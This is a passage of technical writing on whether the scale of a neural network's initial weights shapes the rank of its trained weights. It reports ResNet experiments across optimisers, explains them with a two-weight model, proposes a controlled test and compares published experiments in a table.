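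If practical training erased all trace of the initialisation scale, that scale could not explain the final rank. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, tested how much of its influence remains in ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. They varied the scale of the initial weights 25-fold and measured the resulting spread in test accuracy, in percentage points. For a nine-layer network with batches of 128, they found:

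| Training method | Spread |
|---|---|
| Stochastic gradient descent, step size 0.001 | 26.5 |
| Adam, same step size | 4.3 |
| Muon, same step size | 4.0 |
| Gradient descent with step size 0.01 and weight decay 0.01 | 0.3 |
| Standard recipe with large steps, momentum, weight decay and augmented images | 0.0 |

With the small step size, stochastic gradient descent fitted at least 99.5% of the training labels at every scale. Extending training from 300 to 5,000 epochs barely changed the spread, so stopping too early did not cause it.

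Das and colleagues explain the differences with the two-weight model. Gradient flow preserves the imbalance a² − b² set at initialisation. Over K steps, mini-batch noise erodes it by order Kη²/B, weight decay by order Kηλ, and Adam by order Kη. For the runs with step size 0.001, these formulas give about 0.0007 for the noise and 93 for Adam. If weight decay multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ at every step, it multiplies the imbalance by about e^(−2Kηλ) over K steps. This factor is 15% for Kηλ = 0.94 and 0.008% for Kηλ = 4.7. In runs with step size 0.01, the first value left a spread of 17.4 points and the second left less than 1 point.

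These measurements cover accuracy and the size of the weights, but not their rank. The networks also use batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's values across the batch. Doubling the weights before this step leaves the function unchanged and halves their gradient, so the initial scale mainly affects how fast the weights change direction. Small weights in such a network are not close to the saddle at zero that causes low rank in other networks. Hang and colleagues still found an effect of initialisation scale when pretraining language models with Adam, so the effect does not always disappear within a realistic training budget.

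### An experiment that isolates initialisation

A controlled test would multiply one random draw of weights by several values of α and change nothing else. To remove the other causes of low rank, it would use plain gradient descent on the full dataset, without weight decay or normalisation layers, and with steps small enough that halving them does not affect the result.

The networks should be compared at equal training loss instead of after equal numbers of steps. Smaller initial weights take longer to grow away from zero, so at a fixed step one network might still be learning its first direction while another has finished. The rank should also be measured throughout training, because low rank before the first drop in the loss can disappear later.

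Both the weights W_t and their change W_t − W₀ need tracking, since the initialisation scale α can affect them differently. In the regression problem of Varre and colleagues, increasing α raises the first layer's stable rank from near 1 to near its maximum, but with one output and white inputs, the change has rank one at every α. The larger random initial weights hide the same kind of learning. If the change instead has higher rank at larger α, initialisation has altered what the network learns.

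Several published experiments contain parts of this test:

| Experiment | What it varied | What it measured | Main difference from the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varre and colleagues, small linear and ReLU networks | Initialisation scale | Singular values of the first layer | Does not track the change |
| Jacot and colleagues, matrix completion | Variance exponent and width | Rank of the product matrix | Does not track single layers or their change |
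| Boix-Adserà and colleagues, vision transformer | Initialisation scale | Stable rank of the change | Uses Adam |
| Das and colleagues, ResNets | Initialisation scale | Accuracy and weight size | Does not measure rank |
| Xu and colleagues, networks with several activations | Activation function | Singular values and the change | Does not vary the scale |
| Singh, matrix completion on satellite and aerial images | Optimiser | Effective rank at equal training loss | Does not vary the scale |

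Varre and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 20 neurons on ten examples labelled by a network with two neurons, using gradient flow without weight decay. At the smaller of two initialisation scales, the first layer became approximately rank 2. At a scale 100 times larger, it kept a high rank and its neurons did not learn the two target directions. This higher rank may come only from the random initial weights. Subtracting them from the final weights would show whether the change during training also had a higher rank.
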